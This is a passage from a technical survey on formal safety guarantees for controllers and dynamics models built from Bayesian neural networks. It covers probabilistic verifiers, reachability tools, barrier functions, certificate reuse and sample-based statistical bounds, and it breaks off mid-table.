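A guarantee in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set, would need no margin. However, Adams and colleagues report that an earlier method with such guarantees generally becomes uninformative even over short horizons.

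Each of these bounds covers one time step. A puck that is in the goal at step $N$ and was never outside $S$ and $G$ before then has satisfied the reach-avoid property, so

$$P_{\text{reach}} \ge \Pr[x_N \in G] - \sum_{k<N} \Pr[x_k \notin S \cup G].$$

A failure probability of 0.0046 at each of 50 steps therefore adds up to 0.23. The sum overstates the risk because it counts a puck ten times if the puck spends ten steps inside the obstacle.

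In one test, Adams and colleagues steer a system past obstacles and conclude that none of the possible distributions enters them "in expectation". This conclusion covers only the mean of each distribution. The mean can avoid an obstacle that half the trajectories hit, and it can also lie inside one that nearly all of them avoid. A guarantee about trajectories would require the bounds above.

### Adding uncertainty about the weights

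These results assume that $f$ is known and that the noise has the same distribution everywhere. A Bayesian neural network satisfies neither assumption. Its sampled networks may nearly agree where data is plentiful and differ widely elsewhere, so the spread of their predictions depends on the state.

One can treat the disagreement between networks as noise by adding its largest value anywhere to $d$. This maximum occurs where data is scarcest, so the resulting error bound includes uncertainty from regions the system may never visit. If predictions differ from the average network's by up to 0.05 and $L = 0.9$, the disagreement adds 0.5 to the bound in the long run.

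Including the random weights in the calculation is more precise. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (2025) bounds the error for nonlinear functions of an uncertain random vector and applies the result to stochastic systems over finite and infinite horizons, with tests in up to ten dimensions. In principle, that vector could contain both the state and the weights, but a finite set of points represents many independent Gaussian weights poorly. For the 554 weights of the puck's model, halving the $W_2$ error of a one-point approximation would take at least $2^{554}$ points, which is more than $10^{166}$.

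A 2024 method by Adams and colleagues avoids this by going through the network layer by layer. It replaces the values in a layer with a finite set of points and applies the activation to each. A layer with Gaussian weights produces a Gaussian output for each point, so the next layer has a mixture of Gaussians. Repeating this gives a mixture for the network's output and a proven bound on its $W_2$ distance from the true output distribution. The method covers trained posteriors from variational inference and allows correlated weights.

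Using more points and larger mixtures can make the bound as small as desired, but the computation required grows with the depth of the network. Fairly small mixtures were accurate in practice. For a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and a single input, the paper shows a mixture with ten components.

However, the guarantee holds only at a finite set of inputs, while a trajectory can pass through any state. The method for known dynamics also replaces the state with a finite set of points, so the two methods could be combined. At each point, the 2024 method would give a mixture for the next state. We would still need a bound on how much the output distribution changes between points.

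For redrawn weights such a bound exists. Pair the true and approximate states as before, and use the same weight draw for both members of a pair. If the network with weights $w$ increases distances by at most $L_w$, then

$$e_{k+1} \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[L_w^2]}\;e_k + d,$$

with distances measured in $W_2$ and the error of the mixtures included in $d$. This works because a new draw is independent of the current state. Individual networks may have large values of $L_w$, as long as the average of the squares is finite.

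This recursion can be badly wrong for fixed weights. Let $L_w$ be 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability and $d = 0.01$. The square root is 1.005, so the bound for redrawn weights is 0.57 after 50 steps. If the weights are drawn once and kept, the bound is 0.1 for half of the posterior and 11.6 for the other half. To get a guarantee for fixed weights, an engineer can propagate a separate ball for each of the 500 sampled networks and average the resulting safety bounds. Each network then has known dynamics, so the 2025 method applies directly, but it takes 500 times as much computation.

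The 2024 method also approximates the joint distribution of the outputs at several inputs, which retains the dependence between outputs produced by the same network. A calculation with fixed weights needs this information. But the joint distribution has a separate set of coordinates for each input, and the trajectory could visit many points, so the calculation would become much larger.

### Verifiers for random inputs

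If only the probability of a safe outcome matters, we don't need the full distribution of the state. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) computes bounds on the probability that an ordinary ReLU network with random inputs satisfies a linear condition on its output. It applies branch and bound by splitting the input of each ReLU at zero. The ReLU is linear on each side of zero because it outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged.

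Take the network $1 - \max(0, x)$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution and positive outputs are safe. The output is safe if $x < 1$, which has probability 0.841. For $x$ between −3 and 3, the line $(x+3)/2$ is never below $\max(0,x)$. Using this line, the verifier can prove safety only for $x < -1$, which has probability about 0.16. It then splits the problem at $x = 0$. The negative half is always safe and contributes 0.5, and the positive half is safe up to $x = 1$ and contributes 0.341, which gives the exact total of 0.841.

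When there are more neurons, the verifier repeatedly splits the case with the widest gap between its bounds. Wang and Tsiotras prove that this always terminates with the right answer for ReLU networks. In their experiments, however, they estimate the probabilities of the cases by sampling, so the published results hold only with a statistical confidence, which is above 99.99% for nearly all problems.

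Each method had two minutes per problem to decide whether the probability of a correct result was at least 0.95. For MNIST classifiers with six hidden layers of 256 units, the better variant settled all the problems, compared with 23% for each of the two earlier methods. With ten layers of 1,024 units, it settled 57%. It also settled every problem on small control networks with two to five inputs. But on aircraft collision avoidance networks with five inputs, it settled 48%, while an earlier method that divides the input space settled 92%.

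Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, also divide the input space into boxes. They look for safe and unsafe boxes and add up their probabilities to bound the probability of safety from both sides, as the earlier methods do with weight boxes. To place the boxes, the algorithm samples inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs and fits them with a regression tree, whose leaves are non-overlapping boxes.

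For one of the collision avoidance networks, the method proved in 47 seconds that the probability of safety was between 0.985 and 1. A basic branch-and-bound method had not finished after two hours. The gap between the bounds was below 0.08 for all nine networks tested. For rocket landing controllers with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, so in the worst case the method left most of the probability undecided.

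Both verifiers cover a single pass through a network with a known input distribution, but neither returns an output distribution that could serve as the input to the next step. One way around this is to unroll the closed loop into one network whose random inputs are the initial state and all the noise values. The verifier then uses the actual distribution of the noise, which avoids the worst-case drift that weakened unrolling earlier.

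With 25 steps, the puck has 104 random inputs, which is far too many for methods that divide the input space but well within the range BaB-prob handles. The unrolled model has 1,250 hidden units, about as many as the six-layer MNIST classifiers, but it is much deeper and the policy adds more units. Wang and Tsiotras don't test unrolled systems, so the method could still fail at this depth.

Random weights create another problem because a layer multiplies them by random inputs. Splitting the ReLUs no longer makes the function linear, and the proof that the verifier always finishes with the right answer no longer applies. A posterior of 500 samples avoids this problem because the engineer can again treat each network separately.

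Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, address input distributions that are only partly known. An interval belief structure divides the values of one variable into intervals and gives lower and upper limits for the probability of each. A copula describes how several variables depend on each other, and an imprecise copula gives limits for this dependence. For example, if two coordinates are each safe with probability 0.9, the probability that both are safe is 0.81 if they are independent, but can be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9 if their dependence is unknown.

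The method carries these limits through every layer and returns output limits in the same form. In principle these, including the dependence between position and velocity, could serve as the input to the next step. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer, and the number of intervals also grows exponentially at each layer. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues leave an implementation to future work, and their theory treats the network's weights as fixed numbers.

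### Reachable sets for neural controllers

Tools for neural feedback loops replace the distribution with a set of possible states. In *The FaBRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) consider a fixed ReLU controller for a system with known equations and bounded disturbances. They aim to prove that every trajectory reaches the goal and avoids the unsafe states, so the result involves no probabilities.

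FaBRIC computes forward sets from the starting states for most of the horizon, and backward sets from the goal or the obstacle for the last few steps. To prove that the system reaches the goal, it needs an underestimate of the set of states that are certain to get there. If the last forward set lies inside this underestimate, every trajectory reaches the goal. To prove that the system is safe, it needs an overestimate of the set of states that might still hit the obstacle. The last forward set must not touch this overestimate, and no forward set may touch the obstacle.

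To compute the overestimate, the tool starts with the whole operating region and solves optimisation problems for the smallest and largest possible value of each coordinate. These values define a box, which becomes the new region. The tool then repeats the calculation, because its approximations are tighter on a smaller region. On a model of an aircraft's orientation with six state coordinates, this method gave a set almost 3,000 times smaller in volume than an earlier tool's. For the underestimate, the tool uses sampled states to choose a candidate box, then proves with a forward calculation that the whole box leads to the goal.

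The table compares the time for forward analysis alone with the total time that FaBRIC needs to prove both properties, for the largest controllers.

| System | Steps | Forward only (s) | FaBRIC (s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cart | 20 | 3.3 | 25.6 |
| Simple car | 50 | 2,928 | 793 |
| Aircraft orientation | 10 | 7,223 | 14,841 |

Working from both ends helped with the car's long horizon but slowed the other two proofs. For the aircraft, proving safety alone was faster than forward analysis, but proving arrival took longer.

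A Bayesian dynamics model would add a set of possible next states for every state and action. The engineer could compute forward sets that allow any weights in a weight box at each step. If all the trajectories succeed, the posterior mass $p$ of the box gives the same guarantees as a uniform certificate: $p$ if the weights are fixed and $p^N$ if they are redrawn at each step. The sets would be larger than fixed weights require, because they also include trajectories that use different weights at different steps.

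The engineer could instead run the tool once for each of 500 sampled networks and count the successful proofs. If a neural network model is no harder to analyse than the car's equations, each run would take 793 seconds, as it did for the car, and all 500 would take 4.6 days on one machine. The count would be a guarantee for fixed weights. If the model has Gaussian noise, the engineer would again have to cut off the noise's tails and allow for the worst case at every step.

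## Guarantees without a time limit

A robot that runs all day has no natural last step, so its engineer may want a guarantee that holds for every horizon at once. This differs from certifying a long finite horizon because small risks accumulate. Suppose the weights are redrawn at each step and, from every safe state, the next step fails with probability at least $\delta$. The probability of staying safe for $N$ steps is then at most $(1-\delta)^N$, which tends to 0 as $N$ grows. With $\delta = 0.001$, it is at most 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 10,000.

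With Gaussian noise, the system eventually leaves any bounded safe set with probability one. The mean predictions from a bounded set are also bounded, so the chance of leaving at each step never falls below some positive minimum. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, give this as a reason why a finite horizon is no real restriction. The argument doesn't apply if the run can end. A puck that has reached its goal can no longer fail, so a reach-avoid probability can be high even without a time limit.

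Gaussian weights usually make the action unbounded even without noise, so Lechner and colleagues describe Bayesian policies as typically "unsafe by default". Limiting the size of the action doesn't solve this. In one of their test systems, a coordinate moves by at most 0.2 per step and must stay between −1.2 and 1.2. Twelve draws in a row that push upward with full force take it out of this range from any safe state. If each draw does this with probability at least 1%, every block of 12 steps fails with probability at least $10^{-24}$, so the probability of staying safe forever is zero, although the first failure could take far longer than the life of any machine.

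With fixed weights, as explained earlier, the probability of staying safe for ever can be positive.

### Restricting the weights of a policy

Lechner and colleagues get around the problem by changing the policy. They consider a system with known, deterministic dynamics and a Bayesian neural network as its policy. Each weight, with posterior mean $\mu_i$, may only take values in the interval $[\mu_i - \epsilon, \mu_i + \epsilon]$. For the resulting weight box, they look for an invariant set $I$ with three properties:

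- $I$ contains every starting state.
- From every state in $I$, every weight vector in the box leads to a next state in $I$.
- $I$ contains no unsafe state.

If such a set exists, every trajectory of the restricted policy is safe at every step. The proof allows the weights to change from step to step, so it covers both fixed and redrawn weights. It also gives certainty instead of a probability, which Lechner and colleagues want because a 99.9% guarantee for a self-driving car is not enough if millions are on the road.

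The invariant set $I$ can have a complicated shape, so a second, ordinary neural network $g$ represents it. A state $x$ belongs to $I$ if $g(x) \ge 0$.

1. Train $g$ to be positive at sampled starting states and negative at sampled unsafe states.
2. Use a constraint solver to look for a state in $I$ and a weight vector in the box that together lead out of $I$.
3. If there is none, look for a starting state outside $I$ or an unsafe state inside it.
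4. Add any counterexample to the training data, retrain $g$, and check again. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, $I$ has all three properties.

A counterexample from the second step is a pair of states, $x$ inside $I$ and its successor $x'$ outside. Retraining can repair it by removing $x$ from $I$ or by adding $x'$ to it.

The solver has to consider every weight vector in the box. Suppose the outputs of a hidden layer are $h_1, h_2, \dots$, which are never negative because the activation is a ReLU. If the next neuron has mean weights $\mu_i$ and mean bias $\mu_0$, its sum $z$ satisfies

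$$\sum_i (\mu_i - \epsilon)h_i + \mu_0 - \epsilon \;\le\; z \;\le\; \sum_i (\mu_i + \epsilon)h_i + \mu_0 + \epsilon.$$

Every value in this range comes from some choice of weights in the box, and each neuron has its own weights, so the constraints describe the possible outputs exactly. The solver also tracks how the neurons depend on each other through the shared input, which interval bound propagation does not. This precision takes a lot of computation, because the solver has to work out which ReLUs are active.

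To find the largest workable $\epsilon$, Lechner and colleagues start with a small value and increase it, reusing the last successful $g$ each time. If the search runs out of time, the printed algorithm returns "Unsafe", but this only means that it found no proof.

### Benchmarks and what the restriction removes

The experiments test the method on three small systems: an unstable linear system with two coordinates, an inverted pendulum with piecewise linear equations, and an agent with three possible moves that has to dodge an approaching intruder. Each policy has one hidden layer of 16 units and comes in two versions, one where only the output layer is Bayesian and one where all layers are.

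The table gives the largest proven $\epsilon$, in standard deviations $\sigma$ of the weights. The last two columns follow from the layer sizes, assuming independent Gaussian weights.

| System | Bayesian layers | Largest $\epsilon$ | Run time (s) | Random weights | Posterior mass in the box |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear system | Output | $2\sigma$ | 760 | 17 | 0.45 |
| | All | $0.5\sigma$ | 96 | 65 | $8 \times 10^{-28}$ |
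| Pendulum | Output | $2\sigma$ | 40 | 17 | 0.45 |
| | All | $1.5\sigma$ | 877 | 65 | $9 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Collision avoidance | Output | $2\sigma$ | 154 | 51 | 0.09 |
| | All | $1.5\sigma$ | 225 | 115 | $7 \times 10^{-8}$ |

To get these results, Lechner and colleagues first simulated trajectories from random states and trained $g$ to predict which ones end in failure. Without this step, the method found no invariant set for collision avoidance and reached only $0.2\sigma$ for the fully Bayesian pendulum. Without retraining on counterexamples, it succeeded in only one of the six cases.

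The collision task is a weak test of an unlimited horizon. The intruder starts at distance 5 and comes one unit closer at every step, so the danger should be over after about five steps. (The paper also gives 5 as the distance at which a collision occurs, which would make some starting states unsafe. It presumably means 0.)

To run the certified policy, the software draws weights from the posterior and rejects any draw outside the box. Rejecting whole weight vectors is impractical when the box holds $8 \times 10^{-28}$ of the mass. If the weights are independent, the software can instead draw each weight separately and redraw only those that fall outside their intervals. For $\epsilon = 0.5\sigma$, it accepts 38% of these individual draws.

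The restricted policy is less random than the original. Truncating a Gaussian weight at $2\sigma$ lowers its standard deviation to 88% of the original value, at $1.5\sigma$ to 74%, and at $0.5\sigma$ to 28%. An engineer who uses the spread of the restricted policy's actions to measure uncertainty will therefore underestimate it. The restricted policy also explores less during training.

For the original policy, the result is only a uniform certificate whose bound $p$ is the mass in the last column.

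An engineer can restrict a policy in this way because the software draws the weights. A dynamics model's posterior instead describes what the real system might be like, and a rejected network could still be the right one. For a dynamics model, too, the result is therefore only a uniform certificate.

The tests use piecewise linear equations so that a mixed-integer linear solver can handle them. Lechner and colleagues list random dynamics, weight sets of other shapes and larger networks as open problems.

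They also sketch how to use the box while the policy is still learning. The robot collects data only with weights from the box. After each training update, the algorithm moves the new means back into the box if they have left it. The policy with the new mean weights is then safe, but random draws around those means may not be, so the algorithm has to compute a new $\epsilon$ before collecting more data.

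### Barrier functions

Gaussian noise eventually carries the state out of any bounded invariant set. A barrier function handles such noise by giving each state a number that measures how much danger it is in. For some constant $c \ge 0$, the function $B$ has to satisfy three conditions:

- $B(x) \ge 0$ for every state.
- $B(x) \ge 1$ for every unsafe state.
- $\mathbb{E}[B(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k = x] \le B(x) + c$ for every safe state $x$.

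The third condition says that the expected danger grows by at most $c$ per step. It concerns only one step, but it leads to a trajectory guarantee:

$$\Pr[\text{unsafe within } N \text{ steps}] \le B(x_0) + cN.$$

To prove this, we use a copy of the system that freezes as soon as it becomes unsafe, and write $\tilde x_k$ for its state at step $k$. While the state is safe, the expected value of $B$ grows by at most $c$ per step, and after that it doesn't change. So $\mathbb{E}[B(\tilde x_N)] \le B(x_0) + cN$. If the original system has become unsafe at any time up to step $N$, then $\tilde x_N$ is an unsafe state and $B(\tilde x_N) \ge 1$. Since $B$ is never negative, the probability that the system becomes unsafe by step $N$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[B(\tilde x_N)]$.

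With $B(x_0) = 0.01$, $c = 0.0005$ and $N = 50$, the probability of failure is at most

$$0.01 + 0.0005 \times 50 = 0.035.$$

The same function gives 0.51 for 1,000 steps and no information from 1,980 steps onwards.

The simplest candidate barrier function is 0 on all safe states and 1 on all unsafe ones. Then $c$ is the largest one-step probability of failure from any safe state. This is useless for the puck, because there are safe states from which the puck is certain to hit the obstacle on the next step, so $c = 1$. A good barrier function is already close to 1 at safe states where a crash is unavoidable, and small where the puck can still brake or turn.

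The backward recursion needs a separate set of values for each time step, but a barrier function does not. The engineer checks the conditions once and gets a bound for every $N$. The bound also has no factor like $\eta^n$, because the expectation includes the whole noise distribution. However, the single constant $c$ has to be large enough for the worst safe state, and the bound adds this worst-case growth at every step.

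If $c = 0$, the expected value of $B$ never increases, and the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most $B(x_0)$. A system with Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set eventually becomes unsafe with probability 1, so it cannot have such a guarantee with $B(x_0) < 1$. Bounded noise, or noise that fades as the system settles, can allow $c = 0$.

### Barrier functions and the posterior

For a Bayesian dynamics model, the expectation in the third condition can be taken over the weights as well as the noise. The guarantee then holds only if the weights are redrawn at every step, because the proof applies the same average each time, regardless of what happened earlier.

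The earlier model $x_{k+1} = w x_k$, where $w$ is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, shows how badly this can go wrong. States above 2 are unsafe, and this time the system starts at $x_0 = 0.2$. Take $B(x) = x/2$. The average of $w$ is 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}[B(w x)] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 + 1.1)\,\frac{x}{2} = B(x),$$

and $c = 0$. For redrawn weights, the probability of ever exceeding 2 is therefore at most $B(0.2) = 0.1$. With fixed weights it is 0.5, because if $w = 1.1$ the state grows by 10% at every step and passes 2 at step 25.

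For fixed weights, the third condition has to hold for each weight vector separately, with an expectation over the noise alone:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\left[B_w\big(f^w(x, \pi(x)) + v\big)\right] \le B_w(x) + c_w.$$

Each network may have its own barrier function $B_w$ and constant $c_w$. Averaging the resulting bounds over the posterior, and using 1 for networks without a valid barrier function, gives a bound on the probability of failure. Suppose that 480 of 500 sampled networks have a bound of 0.035 and the search fails for the other 20. The probability of failure is then at most

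$$\frac{480 \times 0.035 + 20 \times 1}{500} = 0.074.$$

With redrawn weights, the same function has to work for all the networks, since the next step may use any of them. If a common $B$ and $c$ satisfy the condition for every weight vector separately, they also satisfy it on average, and the guarantee covers both cases. Satisfying it for every weight vector is harder, and with unbounded Gaussian weights some networks will usually violate it. The engineer then has to exclude those networks and subtract their probability from the guarantee.

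### Neural barrier functions

Barrier functions have traditionally been polynomials. An engineer can find them with sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. But low-degree polynomials fit complicated obstacles poorly.

Mathiesen and colleagues train a neural network as the barrier function instead, for systems with known equations and additive noise. The training loss penalises violations of the conditions and includes the final bound on the probability of failure. To check the trained network, they divide the state space into cells and enclose $B$ between linear functions in each cell. They also divide the possible noise values into cells and bound $B(x_{k+1})$ by functions linear in the state and the noise. As in BNN-DP, linear bounds are easy to average, so the method can bound the expectation without sampling. It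 then splits the state cells where the bounds are too loose.

The barrier networks have three hidden layers of 128 units. For a polynomial system with two coordinates, the certified probability of safety was 0.992, compared with 0.681 for the best sum-of-squares polynomial. For a car with three coordinates it was 0.870, while the polynomial method gave 0 or ran out of memory. Both methods did well on a linear system, where the polynomials took minutes and training and checking a network took a few hours.

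With unbounded noise, the state can leave the region that the cells cover. Mathiesen and colleagues set $B$ to 0 outside this region, so their bound leaves out the probability of jumping straight out of it, even though such a jump is a failure under their definition of safety. Setting $B$ to 1 outside would include that probability.

In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) also use polynomials, but for learned dynamics. Their model is a neural network with Gaussian noise and a single weight vector, so there is no posterior over the weights. They bound the network above and below by linear functions in each cell and search for a degree-4 polynomial that satisfies the barrier conditions for everything between those bounds.

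The published probabilities match their formula only for $N = 1$, so they are guarantees for a single step. The growth constant $c$ determines how quickly the guarantee weakens over more steps. For a pendulum model with one hidden layer, $c$ was 0.005, so with the same polynomial the bound would stay above zero for almost 200 steps. For a cart-pole model with four coordinates, $c$ was 0.385 and the one-step guarantee was 0.599. That guarantee falls to about 0.21 after two steps and gives no information after three. A search designed for a longer horizon might find a polynomial with a smaller $c$.

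Mazouz and colleagues can also add a correction to the control input in cells where $B$ grows too much, pushing the predicted state towards the lowest point of $B$. For the same cart-pole model, this reduced $c$ to $10^{-6}$ and raised the one-step guarantee to 0.985. Running for a thousand steps would lower that guarantee by only about 0.001. As with the synthesised puck policies, changing the controller improved the guarantee far more than refining the proof did.

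An engineer with 500 sampled networks could repeat the search for each one and average the bounds. At the published speeds, this would take under four hours for the pendulum with one hidden layer but 78 days for the cart-pole model on a single processor thread.

When weights are redrawn, BNN-DP could in principle bound the expectation in the third condition. If the barrier function is a neural network, it can be attached to the output of the Bayesian dynamics model to form one larger network, whose average output is that expectation. A bound on the average was too weak to certify the next state directly, but it is what this proof requires.

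### Faster verification

Checking a neural barrier function is often the slowest part of the work. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) speeds up this check for deterministic systems in continuous time. Its barrier functions have the opposite sign, so the safe region is where $B \ge 0$. In continuous time, the condition limits how fast $B$ may fall as the system moves. This rate depends on the network's gradient multiplied by the system's velocity.

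Both factors vary within a cell, so linear bounds on each do not directly give a linear bound on their product. The method uses a simple inequality. If $a \ge \underline{a}$ and $b \ge \underline{b}$, then $(a - \underline{a})(b - \underline{b}) \ge 0$, and therefore

$$ab \ge \underline{a}\,b + a\,\underline{b} - \underline{a}\,\underline{b}.$$

The right-hand side contains no product of two varying quantities. Applying the same step layer by layer bounds the gradient itself. Where the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier uses branch and bound.

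On one benchmark, this took 1.66 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for dReal, a solver that works with the exact nonlinear conditions. The method also verified a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. The hardest benchmark took three million cells and 36 minutes. A Bayesian dynamics model predicts the next state directly and doesn't need the gradient, so the discrete-time method of Mathiesen and colleagues is a closer fit.

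Another way to save time is to check the certificate only where the system is about to go. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, compute the region that the system could reach in the near future and verify the barrier function there while the system is running. With four coordinates and 100 points per direction, a grid over the whole state space has 100 million points, while one along a single trajectory has only 100. The number needed for the region that the monitor checks lies in between. If the check fails, the monitor triggers a backup controller, which must still be able to bring the system to safety in time. Each successful check covers only the next stretch of the run, so the monitor has to keep repeating it.

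### Reusing a certificate after a change

A guarantee without a time limit assumes that the system never changes. If a wet floor makes one room slippery, the old proof no longer applies, and training a new certificate can take a long time. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows how to recover part of the old guarantee when the engineer knows where the dynamics have changed but not how.

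The starting point is a certificate for the reach-avoid property without a time limit. The certificate is a function $C \ge 0$ that is at most 1 on the starting states and at least $1/(1-\rho)$ on the unsafe states, where $\rho$ is the guaranteed probability of success. Outside the goal, wherever $C$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, its expected value must fall by at least a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ per step.

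Multiplying $C$ by $1-\rho$ gives a function that works like a barrier function with $c = 0$ until the system reaches the goal. This function starts at no more than $1-\rho$ and is at least 1 on unsafe states, so the probability of failure is at most $1-\rho$. The steady fall in $C$ also rules out a system that stays safe but never reaches the goal. Since $C$ starts at no more than 1 and is never negative, the system takes at most $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average to reach either the goal or a state where $C$ is at least $1/(1-\rho)$.

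Now suppose the dynamics change inside a region $R$, and let $m$ be the lowest value of $C$ there. By the same argument, the probability of ever entering $R$ before the goal is at most $1/m$. Treating every entry as a failure gives the new guarantee

$$\rho' = \min\left(\rho,\; 1 - \frac{1}{m}\right),$$

which holds whatever happens inside $R$. If $m$ is below 1, the old certificate gives no guarantee. Lutz and colleagues prove that no higher value is possible with the same certificate and no knowledge of the new dynamics. In their example, a robot moves between two rooms with a guarantee of 0.88, and a change in a third room lowers it to 0.70, which corresponds to $m = 3.33$.

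Finding $m$ requires only bounds on $C$ over $R$, which interval bound propagation can provide. In tests with nine rooms, training a certificate from scratch took about 15 minutes on average, and VeRecycle was about a thousand times faster. For routes combining several policies, the average recovered guarantee was 0.38, compared with 0.42 when the verifier refined the old certificates and 0.20 when it started from scratch. VeRecycle can also choose another route. In one case, the guarantee for the original route fell to zero, but the guarantee for a detour was still at least 0.33.

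These certificates assume bounded states and bounded noise, and they use networks that are not Bayesian. Retraining a Bayesian dynamics model usually changes its predictions everywhere, at least slightly, so the engineer can't treat a new posterior as a local change. The formula is more useful where the posterior is too uncertain to trust. If the engineer takes that part of the state space as $R$, the guarantee no longer depends on the model's predictions there.

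## Checking a certificate against samples, the posterior and the real system

The reviewer of a certificate usually receives a number, such as 0.9, with a description of the model and the proof. The number holds for one policy, one posterior and one set of starting states. The reviewer can test it against simulated runs of the model, find out how the engineer obtained the posterior, and then ask what connects the model to the real system.

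### Simulating the certified model

Simulation can reveal a mistake in a certificate. If the proof and the code are correct, the success rate from every certified state is at least the bound, apart from sampling error. Suppose the bound for some state is 0.95, but only 450 of 500 simulated runs from that state succeed. A true probability of 0.95 would give 475 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The result is five standard deviations too low, so the proof or the code almost certainly contains a mistake. Passing this test doesn't confirm the certificate, because the test misses any mistake that leaves the bound below the true probability.

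The simulation must start from the certified states and use the same policy, posterior, noise and horizon as the certificate. It must also redraw the weights at every step if the proof does. Wicker and colleagues' plots for the learned policy on the one-obstacle course show runs from a single initial state, but their bound of 0.212 is an average over the whole state space. The gap between this bound and the simulated success rate of 0.789 therefore doesn't measure how loose the proof is. The text describes runs of the Bayesian model but a caption mentions "the real environment", so it is also unclear which they simulated. A stricter test would start from the states with the highest bounds, including the corners of their cells, because those bounds leave the least room for error.

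If all $n$ runs succeed, the true probability is at least $\gamma^{1/n}$ with confidence $1-\gamma$, because a system with a lower probability would produce $n$ successes in a row less than a fraction $\gamma$ of the time. A hundred runs without a failure therefore give a lower bound of only $0.05^{1/100} = 0.970$ at 95% confidence. The table gives the number of runs needed for other lower bounds when every run succeeds.

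| Probability of success | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

When some runs fail, Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is always enough. The estimated probability lies within $\theta$ of the true one with confidence $1-\gamma$ if

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}.$$

For a margin of 0.01 and 99% confidence, this comes to about 26,500 runs, and halving the margin quadruples the number. The engineer has to fix the number of runs in advance or use a method designed for early stopping, because the stated confidence no longer holds if they keep simulating until the result looks good enough.

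The formula doesn't depend on the horizon, the number of state coordinates or the size of the network, so simulation works for systems that are too large to divide into cells. But the total number of runs rises with the number of separate statements. Suppose an engineer wants an estimate for one state in each of the puck's 30,625 cells, with 99% confidence that all the estimates are within 0.01 at once. That takes about 78,000 runs per cell, or 2.4 billion in total, and the estimates don't cover the other states in each cell.

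### Statistical guarantees for Bayesian networks

*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* combines sampling with proof. The method draws a weight vector from the posterior and uses an ordinary verifier to check the resulting network on all of the infinitely many inputs in the set $T$. It repeats this with new draws to estimate the share of the posterior's networks that are safe. The only uncertainty is in this estimate, because each check is a proof.

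The experiments allow a 7.5% chance that the error exceeds 0.075. Hoeffding's formula (which the paper calls a Chernoff bound) requires 292 networks for this. After every draw, the method also uses a second formula, which requires fewer networks when the share is close to 0 or 1. If the share is at least 0.9, the method needs at most 181 networks. The saving is much larger when the allowed error is smaller. For an error of 0.01, a 1% chance of exceeding it and a share of at least 0.99, the second formula requires about 1,600 networks instead of 26,500.

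Some experiments replace the verifier with an attack, which searches for an input that changes the network's answer. This makes it possible to test a convolutional network with 4.3 million weights. However, an attack that finds nothing doesn't prove that the network is safe, so these results apply only to the attack used.

The same statistics apply when an engineer runs a reachability tool on each sampled network to get a guarantee for its fixed weights. If 299 independent draws all pass, then with 95% confidence, at least 99% of the posterior mass is on networks that would pass. A network has to count as a failure if the tool can't determine whether it passes.

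Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) rely on simulation alone in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*. Their Bayesian neural network steers a car in the CARLA driving simulator using images from a front camera. At each step it averages over the posterior and picks the most probable steering angle, so the randomness in a run comes from the simulated traffic and weather. A run is safe if the car stays within marked boundaries for the whole horizon.

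In one test the car enters a roundabout and takes the first exit. All the training data came from clear weather at noon, but the test included other weather conditions. The estimated probability of a safe run was 0.766 for a posterior from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 0.91 for one from variational inference, and 0.58 for Monte Carlo dropout, a low-compute approximation that randomly switches off parts of the network. Each estimate has a margin of 0.05, which requires 738 runs for 95% confidence or 1,060 for 99%. The paper doesn't state its confidence level, so a reviewer can't use the margin.

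These probabilities depend on the mix of scenarios. In the training weather, only the dropout network had a perfect score. It scored 0.87 over all conditions except rain, and 0.58 with rain included. More rain in the mix would lower the score further. A proven bound for every scenario would avoid this dependence, but it requires a model that a verifier can handle, and nobody has written one for a driving simulator with camera images.

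Michelmore and colleagues also use the posterior to warn the driver. The software computes the share of the posterior mass that agrees with the chosen steering angle to within a tolerance. If this share falls below 0.7, the car slows down and alerts the driver, and if it falls below 0.6, the car brakes and hands over control. In an obstacle test under unfamiliar conditions, this monitor raised the share of runs without a collision from 0.00 to 0.90. Under familiar conditions the share was 1.00, and the car never handed over control. A controller with a monitor is a different policy from the controller alone, so it needs its own estimate or certificate.

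### Which posterior the bound covers

Wicker and colleagues certified the one-obstacle course under two approximations of the posterior.

| Policy | Inference method | Simulated success | Average bound | Share with a bound above 0 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned | Variational inference | 0.832 | 0.399 | 0.696 |
| | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 |
| Synthesized | Variational inference | 1.00 | 0.762 | 0.851 |
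| | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 |

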